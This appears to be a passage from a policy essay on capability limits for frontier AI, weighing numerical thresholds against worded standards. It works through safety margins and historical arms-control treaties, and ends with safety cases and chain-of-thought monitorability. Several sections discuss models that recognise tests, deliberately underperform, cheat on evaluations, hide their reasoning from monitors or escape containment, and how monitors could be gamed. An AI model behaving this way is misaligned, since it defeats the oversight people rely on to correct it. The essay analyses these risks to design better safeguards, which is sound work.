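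### When the developer is the judge

In ordinary law, courts apply a standard and publish their reasons. After enough cases, drivers know fairly well what counts as unreasonable driving, so the standard slowly becomes something like a rule. Frontier AI has no such court. When OpenAI decided that trials on a browser and an operating system were enough to rate Astra as Critical, it set a useful example of how to read "many hardened real-world critical systems". But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI itself has to follow that example in future decisions.

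A court also has the advantage of judging after the event, when it knows, for example, that a car crashed. Waiting for harm is unacceptable when a model might help someone make a weapon, so the evaluator has to decide before release what the model would do when strangers use it. The usual argument for a standard is that the person applying it will know more than the person who wrote it. That is still true here because the evaluator can examine the model, but she knows much less than a court would.

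Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) apply the distinction to frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules*, using "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards. They advise governments to begin mainly with principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and to let the requirements become more rule-like over time. They allow for a mix of the two, since a law, a regulation and a voluntary technical standard can each add detail, and some requirements may be ready for precise rules long before others.

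Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven explicit assumptions. Two are that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are new. Pachocki supports both when he says that OpenAI does not know which abilities its next models will have. Schuett and colleagues also assume that developers are best placed to improve safety practices and can cope with legal uncertainty, and that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

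The remaining two assumptions, that developers' incentives differ from the public interest and that regulators have limited expertise and information, fit a standard less well. A standard leaves interpretation to developers, who have a motive to be lenient, and regulators may not notice when they are. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues want regulators and third parties to supervise compliance closely, and governments to build up expertise urgently.

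The case for starting with principles depends on a supervisor, so it doesn't carry over to OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, which has none so far. International Business Times questions whether a voluntary agreement among competitors would hold without government enforcement. Schuett and colleagues note that firms may do too much or too little under a principle, depending on their attitude to risk. Among rivals, this means that a cautious company stops early while a bolder competitor sells its product.

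American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and later moved towards principles, according to Schuett and colleagues. This also weakens the historical case for starting with principles and making them more precise over time. Perhaps regulators there had learned enough to trust their own judgment. In AI, writing good rules and applying a standard well require largely the same expertise, which is scarce.

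### How often a number gives the wrong verdict

Suppose that developers have agreed not to deploy any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, and that a company has a model whose true horizon is 50 hours. The company can only estimate that horizon. Assume that the error is lognormal, so the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, and that 95 percent of estimates fall within a factor of 3.5 of the truth. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol differs from the top of its interval by a factor of about 3.5.

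The spread of the error, on a logarithmic scale, is

> σ = ln(3.5) / 1.96 ≈ 0.64

and the chance that the model passes is the chance that the estimate comes out below 40:

> P(pass) = Φ(ln(40/50) / 0.64) = Φ(−0.35) ≈ 36 percent

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a given point. Even if the company follows the protocol faithfully, it can have more than a one-in-three chance of clearing a model that breaks the limit.

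| True horizon | Chance of passing a 40-hour ceiling | Chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 86 percent | 14 percent |
| 30 hours | 67 percent | 33 percent |
| 50 hours | 36 percent | 36 percent |
| 100 hours | 8 percent | 8 percent |
| 140 hours | 2.5 percent | 2.5 percent |

A numerical threshold works well for models far from the limit but badly for models near it. Companies that benefit from more capable models will tend to build close to the limit, so these difficult cases may be common.

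Retesting can make this worse. If the company tests its 50-hour model three times, with independent errors, and relies on the lowest result, the chance of passing rises to 74 percent. If it has to average the three results (on the logarithmic scale), the chance falls to about 27 percent. In practice, the same unrepresentative tasks would distort every run, so the errors would not be independent and averaging would help less. A limit should therefore state how many tests count and how to combine their results.

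An evaluator applying a standard in words can also be misled by a lucky reading, because she has the same noisy evidence. If the standard forbids models that can "work alone for dangerously long periods", she still has to decide how high an estimate must be before she objects. A cautious evaluator might object to any model that measures above 20 hours. She would wrongly clear the 50-hour model only 8 percent of the time, but she would also stop a harmless 30-hour model 74 percent of the time. A lenient evaluator who objected only at readings of 80 hours or more would clear the 50-hour model 77 percent of the time.

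Both evaluators could truthfully say that they had applied the standard. The error now depends on their judgment, and outsiders can no longer calculate it because the evaluators may never write down the reading at which they would have said no. With a numerical threshold, anyone who knows the spread can calculate the table above and object to it before the first model is evaluated.

The evaluator has one advantage, since she can look at other evidence, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, but the gain may be modest. Combining the estimate with a second, equally precise and independent one would reduce the chance of clearing the 50-hour model from 36 percent to 31 percent. Other evidence helps much more when it shows that a measurement has failed altogether, for example because the model cheated.

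### When a number becomes a target

The calculation assumes that the measure still tracks the danger after it becomes a limit. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. A measure of the money supply might follow spending closely for years, but once the authorities restricted what it counted, banks and their customers had reason to switch to forms of credit it left out. People now apply Goodhart's law to targets of all kinds.

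An example with invented figures shows how the law would work for log-perplexity. Suppose each $1 billion a company spends on pretraining adds one unit of ability and lowers this loss by 0.01, while each $1 billion spent on later training adds one unit of ability but leaves the loss unchanged. For several years the company spends $5 billion a year on each. An analyst sees ability rise by 10 units a year while the loss falls by 0.05, and concludes that the loss is an excellent guide to ability. The industry then forbids any further fall in the loss. The company moves its whole $10 billion into later training, and ability rises by another 10 units in a year while the loss stays the same.

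Nobody in this example has cheated, and the analyst's data were correct for a company with no reason to care how it divided its budget. Mowshowitz noticed a flat stretch in OpenAI's perplexity values between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when no limit applied. A binding limit would probably make such stretches longer and more frequent. In practice, returns would diminish if a company put all its money into later training, which would soften the effect, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

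Some measures are more vulnerable to Goodhart's law than others. A company that lowers its training compute to stay under a cap will generally end up with a weaker model, although it will work harder on efficiency. A score on a published set of questions is much easier to keep low, because a developer can leave out the training data that would raise it and lose little of commercial value. A drafter should ask what a company would have to sacrifice to improve its number, because a number that can be improved without losing anything customers pay for will soon be a poor measure of capability.

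Companies can go further and game a test outright. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which fitted its diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to American regulators. A standard such as "cars must be reasonably clean in normal use" would have been harder to cheat, but regulators would have needed to measure cars on the road, which is how researchers uncovered the fraud.

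Companies can also aim at a standard in words, by learning what persuades the panel and supplying it. This is less reliable than aiming at a score, because the panel can change its mind. That also makes it hard for an honest company to know what it has to do.

### The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests

Arms control agreements between states that deeply distrusted each other have used both standards in words and numerical thresholds. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Neither ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit from 1976.

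Each side estimated the other's yields from seismic waves recorded far away. Seismologists convert the magnitude of the waves into a yield with a formula of this kind (the slope is a round figure):

> magnitude = a + 0.8 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the geology. The rock deep beneath the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the waves than the older, more stable rock beneath the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. An explosion of the same size therefore registered as larger in Kazakhstan. If the difference was 0.35 units of magnitude, an American analyst who used the Nevada formula would have read a 150-kiloton Soviet test as about 410 kilotons. If she corrected for only 0.2 units, she would still have read it as about 230 kilotons.

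American officials knew they had to make a correction, but experts disagreed about its size. In 1984 the Reagan administration reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. Several seismologists outside the government replied that, with the right correction, the Soviet tests were within the limit. In 1986 the CIA adopted a method that gave lower estimates. Two years later the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with compliance.

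The seismic estimates were also subject to random error, and American officials put their uncertainty at about a factor of two. If the Soviet Union had carried out twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, about ten would have measured above the limit, and about four above 200 kilotons, even with a perfect correction for geology. The negotiators had foreseen some trouble of this kind and recorded an understanding that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, so even this very precise treaty needed a judgment about what was "slight".

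The treaty's protocol also called for each side to give the other the yields of some past tests, which would have let analysts calibrate the formula and could have settled the dispute. But the exchange was due only on ratification, which the Reagan administration would not seek without better verification, so the dispute itself blocked the data.

The two governments resolved the problem in 1988, when each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The Americans lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it, a method they considered accurate to about 30 percent. A 1990 protocol gave each side the right to make such measurements at tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty came into force that December, seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

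The earlier calculation also applies to a test of 187.5 kilotons, which exceeds the limit by a quarter, as a 50-hour model exceeds a 40-hour ceiling. With an uncertainty of a factor of two, the test would appear legal 26 percent of the time. The better method, with an uncertainty of 30 percent, would reduce that to about 5 percent. Governments achieved this improvement by giving each other access, without changing the number in the treaty.

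A number helped because both sides were arguing about the same quantity, and new evidence could move them closer together. But the limit on the size of tests only loosely limited the size of weapons, which was what people cared about. American designers tested components and reduced-yield versions, and in the late 1980s the United States deployed the W88 warhead, with a publicly estimated yield of 475 kilotons.

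### The capability to counter a strategic missile

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restricted defenses against long-range nuclear missiles because each side feared that a good defense would encourage its rival to strike first. To stop either side from building a forbidden defense under another name, the negotiators also barred both sides from giving other missiles, launchers or radars "capabilities to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory", and from testing them for that purpose.

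This is a capability limit in words, much like those in frontier safety frameworks. It has the same weakness, since any good air defense missile might hit a strategic missile by luck. During the Cold War, American officials suspected that the Soviet Union was upgrading its air defenses to counter strategic missiles. In the 1990s, the United States wanted to build defenses against shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq had fired in the Gulf War, and Russia in turn worried about what the new interceptors could do.

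The two countries began negotiating a dividing line in late 1993 and signed the results, with three other former Soviet states, in September 1997. These "demarcation" texts expressed the words as speeds and ranges. An interceptor that flew no faster than 3 kilometers per second was acceptable as long as nobody tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometers per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometers. An intercontinental missile travels at about 7 kilometers per second, which is faster than any target permitted in those tests.

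For faster interceptors, the parties could agree only on the limits for test targets and a ban on basing such interceptors in space. Each country still judged for itself whether a particular fast system complied with the treaty's original wording. The parties thus used numbers to settle the easier cases but left the most capable systems to the standard in words.

Critics in the United States objected that even a permitted interceptor might have some ability against strategic missiles. A system might be able to intercept faster targets than those used in its tests, and satellites could give an interceptor better tracking data than its own radar provided. AI evaluators face similar problems, since a model may be able to do more than it did in testing, and outside tools could add to its abilities.

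The numbers never took effect, so nobody can say how well they would have worked. President Clinton did not submit the texts to the Senate, where many Republicans opposed them, and the United States left the whole treaty in 2002. The episode shows that rivals who agree on words may need years to turn them into numbers, and that by then one side may no longer want the agreement.

### Biological agents without a peaceful purpose

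The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, sets its limits in words, with no list of forbidden germs and no permitted quantities. Countries may not develop or keep biological agents or toxins of types and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The drafters had good reason to write it this way, because laboratories need dangerous germs to make vaccines against them.

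The wording covers organisms engineered with methods that did not exist in 1972, and countries have never had to amend it. A list of named agents would have needed constant revision, and countries that distrusted one another would have had to agree to each change.

But the convention has no verification system, and the Soviet Union violated it with a secret program that employed tens of thousands of people, partly behind a civilian organization called Biopreparat. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the matter stayed in dispute until President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

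The wording was only partly to blame for this. The Soviet program broke the convention on any reading, and a country willing to hide a weapons program would also have hidden a breach of a numerical limit. The wording mattered more when people knew the facts and still disagreed. In 2001, the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live germs, to learn how to defend against it. Officials had disagreed about whether the convention allowed this. More measurements would not have helped them, because the question was what the work was for.

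Governments spent more than six years negotiating a protocol to add declarations and laboratory visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defense work and commercial secrets. AI companies raise the same objection to inspection, and it has some merit. But a standard without inspectors has to rely on trust, and the convention shows that this can fail badly.

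### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Limits on AI capabilities are harder to verify than limits on nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, and the testing country cannot prevent it, so American analysts could collect their own data on every large Soviet test. Even with that data, it was hard to tell whether the Soviet Union was complying. A training run uses a lot of electricity, but nothing that leaves the building reveals how capable the model is, so a company that wants to check its rival's perplexity has no independent data.

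Yield is also a single physical quantity, and both sides already agreed what a kiloton was. Their dispute about geology was over how to measure yield, and a few shared explosions could resolve it. If two companies report different losses because they use different tokenizers, they can resolve that too, but the loss would still be only a proxy for what their systems can do.

An AI model's capabilities can change after a test, unlike a bomb's yield. People can give the model new tools or find a better way to prompt it, so a correct verdict may become wrong a month later. A model may also recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), which a bomb cannot do. Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests, is a closer parallel.

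The Office of Technology Assessment also had many Soviet tests to examine, and their pattern was more informative than any single test. A company releases too few models to establish a pattern of respecting a limit, and by the time it had released enough, the measure would probably have changed. A single breach may also matter far more with AI. One test of 180 kilotons would not have altered the balance of power much, but one model that could help thousands of people make weapons might do irreparable harm once someone had stolen its weights.

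AI capabilities are easier to verify than nuclear tests in some ways. An evaluator with access can test the same model a thousand times, whereas nobody could rerun a nuclear explosion. She can also copy the model, retrain it and examine its internal workings. The main thing missing is an agreement to give evaluators that access.

### When to prefer each form

A number is the better choice when the parties distrust each other's judgment and will have to apply the limit often. All of them need to be able to reproduce the measurement, and its error needs to be small compared with the distance between a harmless model and a dangerous one. A company should also be unable to make its result look safer without giving up some of the dangerous ability. Training compute does well on most of these points but predicts ability less well as algorithms improve. Time horizons relate more closely to what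 models can do, but their error is currently far too large for a limit near the top of METR's range.

A standard in words works better than a number when the danger could take forms that the drafter cannot foresee, when cases are few and unlike one another, or when tests become outdated faster than anyone can replace them. Help with novel biological weapons fits this description. But a standard in words needs a judge who understands the subject, has no stake in the answer and publishes reasons that others can use in the next case. Where the developer judges its own model in private, a crude number may be better than a carefully worded standard, because a number is harder for the company to reinterpret.

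The choice between words and a number can change as knowledge improves. Koessler and colleagues expect that risk thresholds should inform decisions more directly if risk estimates become reliable, and they regard regulators as the most legitimate actors to set them. A drafter could therefore reasonably choose words for a danger today and a number for it in five years. She would have to arrange for the change in advance, since the demarcation talks show how long such a change can take once the parties have something to lose.

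Some parts of a single limit may also be applied more often than others. Under Pachocki's proposal, several companies would have to check the limit repeatedly during training, which favors a number. They would decide perhaps once whether the science of monitoring had advanced enough to allow them to pass the limit, and nobody can yet describe the evidence for that decision. By Kaplow's reasoning, words suit that decision better, provided that someone other than the companies makes it.

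A limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people meets neither set of conditions, because there is no agreed measure or judge yet. Appointing a judge is probably easier than developing a measure, since it requires an agreement rather than a scientific advance.

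## Combining a number with a standard

A drafter who uses both a number and words has to say how the two relate. In the EU's AI Act, a number creates a presumption that companies and regulators can challenge. In many frontier safety frameworks, a number is an early warning that leads to a fuller assessment. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would use a number to set the point where developers must stop and a standard in words to decide when they may continue.

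### A presumption that either side can challenge

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody could apply that wording quickly to every new model, so the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

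The Commission can then override the number in either direction. A developer may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, and the Commission may accept or reject this. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers factors such as the model's size, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and number of users. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months.

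Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model, but the training goes badly and the model ends up far behind the leading ones. Another company uses 4 × 10^24 on a small model that learns from the answers of a very capable large one. If the numerical threshold were the only test, the rules would cover the weak model but not the strong one. Under the Act, the first company can present its poor test results, and the Commission can designate the second company's model, so the threshold mostly determines which side has to make the case.

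Mistakes that burden a company will probably be corrected sooner than mistakes that leave out a dangerous model. A company wrongly covered by the threshold knows it is covered and has good reason to object, whereas the Commission has to find out about a dangerous model below the threshold before it can act. As algorithms improve, a growing number of capable models will fall below 10^25, so the Commission will need to designate models more often unless it changes the number, which the Act allows it to do.

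The Act does not stop anyone from building a model with systemic risk. Its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the Act's category, and applies its procedures to models that the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. A limit on development would have to place the presumption earlier, for example (the wording is invented):

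> A developer may not start a training run of more than N operations unless it first persuades the regulator that the model will stay below the level of concern. The regulator may apply the same rule to a smaller run if it has evidence that the model would reach that level.

### A number as an early warning

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests. A score above one suggests, without proving it, that a model may be High or Critical, and leads to slower and more expensive work such as trials with experts. Google DeepMind has also used "alert thresholds". *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025) quotes a passage saying that when a model reaches one, the company's governance bodies review and approve a response plan. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers some way behind the leaders, starts with preliminary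 evaluations that need few resources. It sets separate thresholds for general capability, abilities that precede a hazard, and hazardous abilities.

An early warning can give many false alarms and still be useful. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 models could really help a novice make a weapon. A cheap written test gives a high score to 190 of these and to 160 of the 800 harmless ones.

| Result of the cheap test | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that such a model is dangerous |
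|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 190 | 160 | 54 percent |
| Low score | 10 | 640 | 1.5 percent |

A low score here is strongly reassuring, but a high score shows little more than the need for a better test. If a company treated the cheap test as the limit, it would stop 160 harmless models and soon face pressure to raise the threshold.

All of this depends on the 95 percent figure. A company can learn it only by giving the better test to some models that scored low as well as those that scored high, and few companies will want to pay for the extra tests. The figure would also fall if models started to recognize the cheap test and deliberately underperform on it.

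### Limit evaluations

The better test needs to be close to the danger that the written standard describes. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposes pairing every tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run and use for an important decision. For chemical and biological weapons, an amateur might work through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon, with the model guiding every step. Such a trial would be slow and expensive, but if the amateur succeeded, the company could hardly claim that its model gave no significant help.

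Karnofsky noted in 2024 that most evaluations were much easier than anything a catastrophe would require. Easy tests are enough while models fail them, but once models pass, a company without a harder test has to guess whether they are dangerous. A limit evaluation is a backstop for that situation. It also sets a target for designing cheaper tests, since a model that fails a cheaper test should almost certainly fail the limit evaluation too.

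One of Karnofsky's criteria for a good tripwire is that its description can guide the design of such a test, and this criterion is useful for checking any standard in words. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity meets it fairly well, and the company's trial of GPT-6 Astra on a real browser was close to a limit evaluation. OpenAI's proposed limit on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" does not meet it, because nobody could tell from those words what experiment to run.

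Even the hardest test that can be run in practice uses a harmless task in place of the real one, so someone has to judge whether the two are equally difficult. Experts may disagree about that as much as they would about "significant help", but they would at least be disagreeing about a specific laboratory task, which they can describe and compare with the real one.

### Setting a safety margin

Both early warnings and stopping points need a safety margin, which is the distance between the level that causes concern and the measured value at which the limit applies. Suppose that developers are worried about models with a true time horizon of 40 hours or more, and that the true value may be as much as 3.5 times the measured one. A company that wants to be reasonably sure of staying below 40 hours must then keep its measured value below

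> 40 / 3.5 ≈ 11.4 hours

This protects the company only on the day of the test. If it tests every three months and horizons double every four months, a horizon can grow between tests by a factor of

> 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.68

so the measured value must stay below

> 11.4 / 1.68 ≈ 6.8 hours

A model with a measured time horizon of 6.8 hours might have a true horizon of almost 24 hours, and its successor could reach 40 hours by the next test. METR's lowest measurement for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, so the model would have narrowly passed with the smaller margin and failed with the larger one.

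The error factor of 3.5 comes from METR's interval for one model, and only under METR's usual rule for counting cheating. It covers only ordinary measurement error, so it would not protect against a model that hid most of its ability during the test. The calculation also assumes a doubling time of four months, but a trend across many models may not describe the next training run at one company.

It also does not include what users discover later. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a 2023 response to OpenAI's first framework, points out that no test team can draw as much out of a model as the internet will after its release, so thresholds have to allow for more than the testers can demonstrate. If a drafter expected users to extend the horizon by half, she would divide by a further 1.5 to get about 4.5 hours.

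#### What the margin costs

With a large margin, a company would have to stop many models that are far below the level of concern. The table shows how often this would happen to a model whose true horizon is below 40 hours, using the lognormal error from the earlier false-pass calculation.

| True horizon | Stopped at 40 hours measured | Stopped at 11.4 hours | Stopped at 6.8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
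| 5 hours | Under 1 percent | 10 percent | 32 percent |
| 10 hours | 2 percent | 42 percent | 73 percent |
| 20 hours | 14 percent | 81 percent | 95 percent |
| 30 hours | 33 percent | 93 percent | 99 percent |

With the threshold at 6.8 hours, nearly three quarters of models with a true horizon of 10 hours would fail, even though the level of concern is 40 hours. The margin is about ten months of progress at the assumed rate. A company that waited that long would lose a lot of money, and its customers would go without the benefits of safe models. Whether the margin is worth these losses depends on how bad a 40-hour model would be, which this calculation doesn't measure.

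A company that tests more often or more precisely can be allowed a smaller margin. Testing every month instead of every three months would raise the line from 6.8 to 9.6 hours. Keeping the three-month interval but cutting the error factor from 3.5 to 2 would raise it to 11.9 hours, and doing both would raise it to 16.8. A limit could include the formula and let each company's line depend on the precision of its tests, which would reward companies for paying for good tests.

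The drafter also needs to leave time for the fuller assessment. If it takes two months and the company keeps training meanwhile, the warning threshold has to be about 4.8 hours. The company could avoid the need for this earlier warning by pausing training until it has the result.

Companies can also schedule tests by the growth of the model instead of by the calendar. OpenAI's early framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, while Anthropic's first policy allowed a fourfold increase. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* preferred OpenAI's interval. It cited evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something that changes the risk might therefore appear over a threefold increase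 or less, and a company that tested only at every fourfold step could miss it. A margin calculated from a smooth doubling rate would not account for such a jump, so frequent tests are needed as well.

### A number that says where to stop

Pachocki would pair a first limit with a statement of "what concretely we'd need to achieve before going beyond it", as quoted in Hindustan Times. He would base the limit on perplexity "and other measurements" but does not say how to combine them. Whether the drafter joins them with "or" or "and" would matter a great deal.

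Suppose that a floor on log-perplexity misses 40 percent of dangerous models, because it ignores gains after pretraining, and that a test of task length misses 30 percent. These figures are invented, and the errors are assumed to be independent. If a developer must stop after crossing either limit, 12 percent of dangerous models get through. If the developer must stop only after crossing both, 58 percent do. Stopping at either limit also stops more harmless models. If each measure wrongly stops 10 percent of them, stopping at either limit blocks 19 percent, while requiring both blocks 1 percent. Because perplexity leaves out so much, a rule that required both would be very weak.

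A trigger can also refer to a known model instead of a number. In August 2026, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models "of Sol capability or higher", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). People inside OpenAI know GPT-5.6 Sol well, so a comparison with it may work better for them than a score. The comparison would work less well between companies, since a rival's model may be stronger than Sol at some tasks and weaker at others.

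### What a safety case has to argue

The second half of Pachocki's standard is the release condition. OpenAI increasingly expects developers to meet such conditions with a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The stated use matters because a good case for training a model in a sealed environment does not justify releasing it to the public. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to development as well as deployment, and defines "safe enough" as not posing unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

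On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star", because AI models develop new complexities at each level of capability and are harder to argue about than aircraft. The guidelines do not cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. It describes measures for alignment, containment and monitoring, which fit together into an argument like this:

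| Claim | Evidence the guidelines would call for | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unlikely to attempt serious harm | Training that does not reward cheating, and a check on how often the model recognizes tests, with levels that block the run | The model behaves well only when it recognizes a test |
| If it tries, it cannot get out | Attacks on the sealed environment by versions of the model from the same run, with repairs to any gaps | A later version is more capable than the ones that did the testing |
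| If containment fails, people notice and stop it in time | Live monitoring that misses very little, automatic pauses, and records that the model cannot alter | The monitor cannot follow what the model is doing |

The levels that block a run are numerical thresholds inside the release condition, so even the part in words can contain numbers.

A safety case must also show that the protections will not all fail together. If each of the three claims has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong, and the failures are independent, all three fail in 1 run out of 1,000. But suppose that in 1 run out of 100 the model is far more capable than anyone expected, and this defeats every protection at once. The chance of total failure is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times higher. Because unexpected capability could have this effect, a safety case that only multiplies the separate risks is not persuasive.

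By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies most on containment and monitoring. It relies more on alignment once the model has wider access, so the safety argument has to change at each stage even if the model stays the same.

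These improvements in procedure do not establish how much evidence is enough. When OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", as Help Net Security reported, a phrase that specifies no amount. An earlier case, in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), shows why the company might find it hard to specify one. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures, added monitoring, and restored limited access. Nobody could have made those evaluations a release condition beforehand, because nobody had seen the failures.

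### Why monitorability would come first

OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. The most useful monitors so far read a model's chain of thought, or written reasoning, so they can easily catch cheating only when the model writes that it intends to cheat.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published in September, Pachocki gave several reasons why the company can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. As pretraining improves, they can do more without writing anything out.

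That last reason connects the two halves of OpenAI's proposal. Lower perplexity means better pretraining, and better pretraining lets a model do more of its thinking where monitors cannot see it. If this is right, a perplexity threshold marks roughly where today's monitors stop being enough, which makes it useful even if no one can predict which dangerous abilities will appear there.

Monitorability also supports the other parts of a safety case. A company that can follow a model's reasoning can tell whether the model behaved well in a test because it recognized the test. If the company can't follow the reasoning, good test results are weak evidence of alignment, and the company has to fall back on containment, which the Hugging Face incident showed it should not rely on alone.

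Rival companies may find this criterion easier to accept than most. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who included Pachocki and other researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), developers file such reports with the EU's AI Office under the EU's code of practice. The article also reports that safety researchers think Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and that Pachocki has warned against a race into unmonitorability. However, reporting a property is a much smaller commitment than stopping work until it improves.

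A model that is easy to monitor can still be dangerous, which is the objection to putting monitorability first. A company might see a model breaking into a computer but respond too slowly to stop it, or a thief might run the model without a monitor. Monitorability is a sensible first criterion if others follow, but a release condition based on it alone would not cover theft, misuse or alignment.

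### What a successor to chain-of-thought monitors would have to show

A company could already announce a successor to chain-of-thought monitors just by giving a new monitor a new name. Pachocki's milestone won't be concrete until someone specifies what the monitor has to achieve, on which models, and who chooses the tests.

OpenAI's researchers have published part of what a drafter would need. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three types of evaluation. In one, testers change something about a task and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the model's behavior. Another asks whether it can tell how the model reached its answer, and the last whether it can recognize some property of the result, such as that the model cheated. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets and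 the code for their measure, called g-mean². This multiplies the share of cases that the monitor correctly flags by the share that it correctly leaves alone:

> g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. This is a sensible measure for research, but it would make a poor milestone by itself. Suppose a company's models take a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and it can choose between two monitors with the same score (the figures are invented):

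| Monitor | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: catches 90 percent, with false alarms on 5 percent of harmless actions | 90 | About 50,000 | 0.855 |
| B: catches 85.5 percent, with false alarms on 0.01 percent | About 86 | About 100 | 0.855 |

Staff could investigate every alarm from monitor B, but monitor A would raise too many. In August, OpenAI expected its teams to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false, and nobody can do that 50,000 times. A milestone should therefore set the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately.

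The standard should also require enough test cases. A monitor that catches all 20 harmful actions in a test might still miss one in eight overall. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent, it would need to catch 299 out of 299, and the cases would have to differ enough for each to count as new evidence.

The choice of models matters as much as the number of cases. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a property of the monitor and the model together, so a good result on last year's model shows little about this year's. The successor would have to work on the most capable models below the limit, including when they write out little or none of their reasoning. It would also have to work on kinds of misbehavior its makers did not prepare for, and keep working after the model is trained further. Guan and colleagues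 warn that monitorability "may be fragile" under different training procedures.

Goodhart's law applies here too. If a company can pass the limit by raising a monitorability score, it has a reason to train its models until their reasoning looks clear to the monitor, whether or not it reflects what they are doing. OpenAI's guidelines already advise against letting automated graders see a model's reasoning during training. A milestone would need a similar rule, and tests that the company has not seen. With these points included, it might read (the wording and figures are invented):

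> No developer may train a model past the limit until an independent panel finds that a monitoring system passes tests the developer has not seen, run on the most capable models below the limit. To pass, the system must catch at least 99 percent of harmful actions and raise at most 1 false alarm per 10,000 harmless actions. It must also meet both thresholds when those models write out none of their reasoning.

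The panel can still test the monitor only on models below the limit, but it has to decide about models above it. If monitoring gets steadily worse as models approach the limit, passing a test just below the limit is weak evidence that the monitor will work above it. The panel could ask for results from several models of increasing capability, and approve only models slightly above the limit until the next test.

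### A precise trigger with a vague release condition

Nobody has agreed to a milestone like this, and OpenAI asks only for "sufficient safeguards" in its essay. A precise trigger may not do any good while the release condition stays vague.

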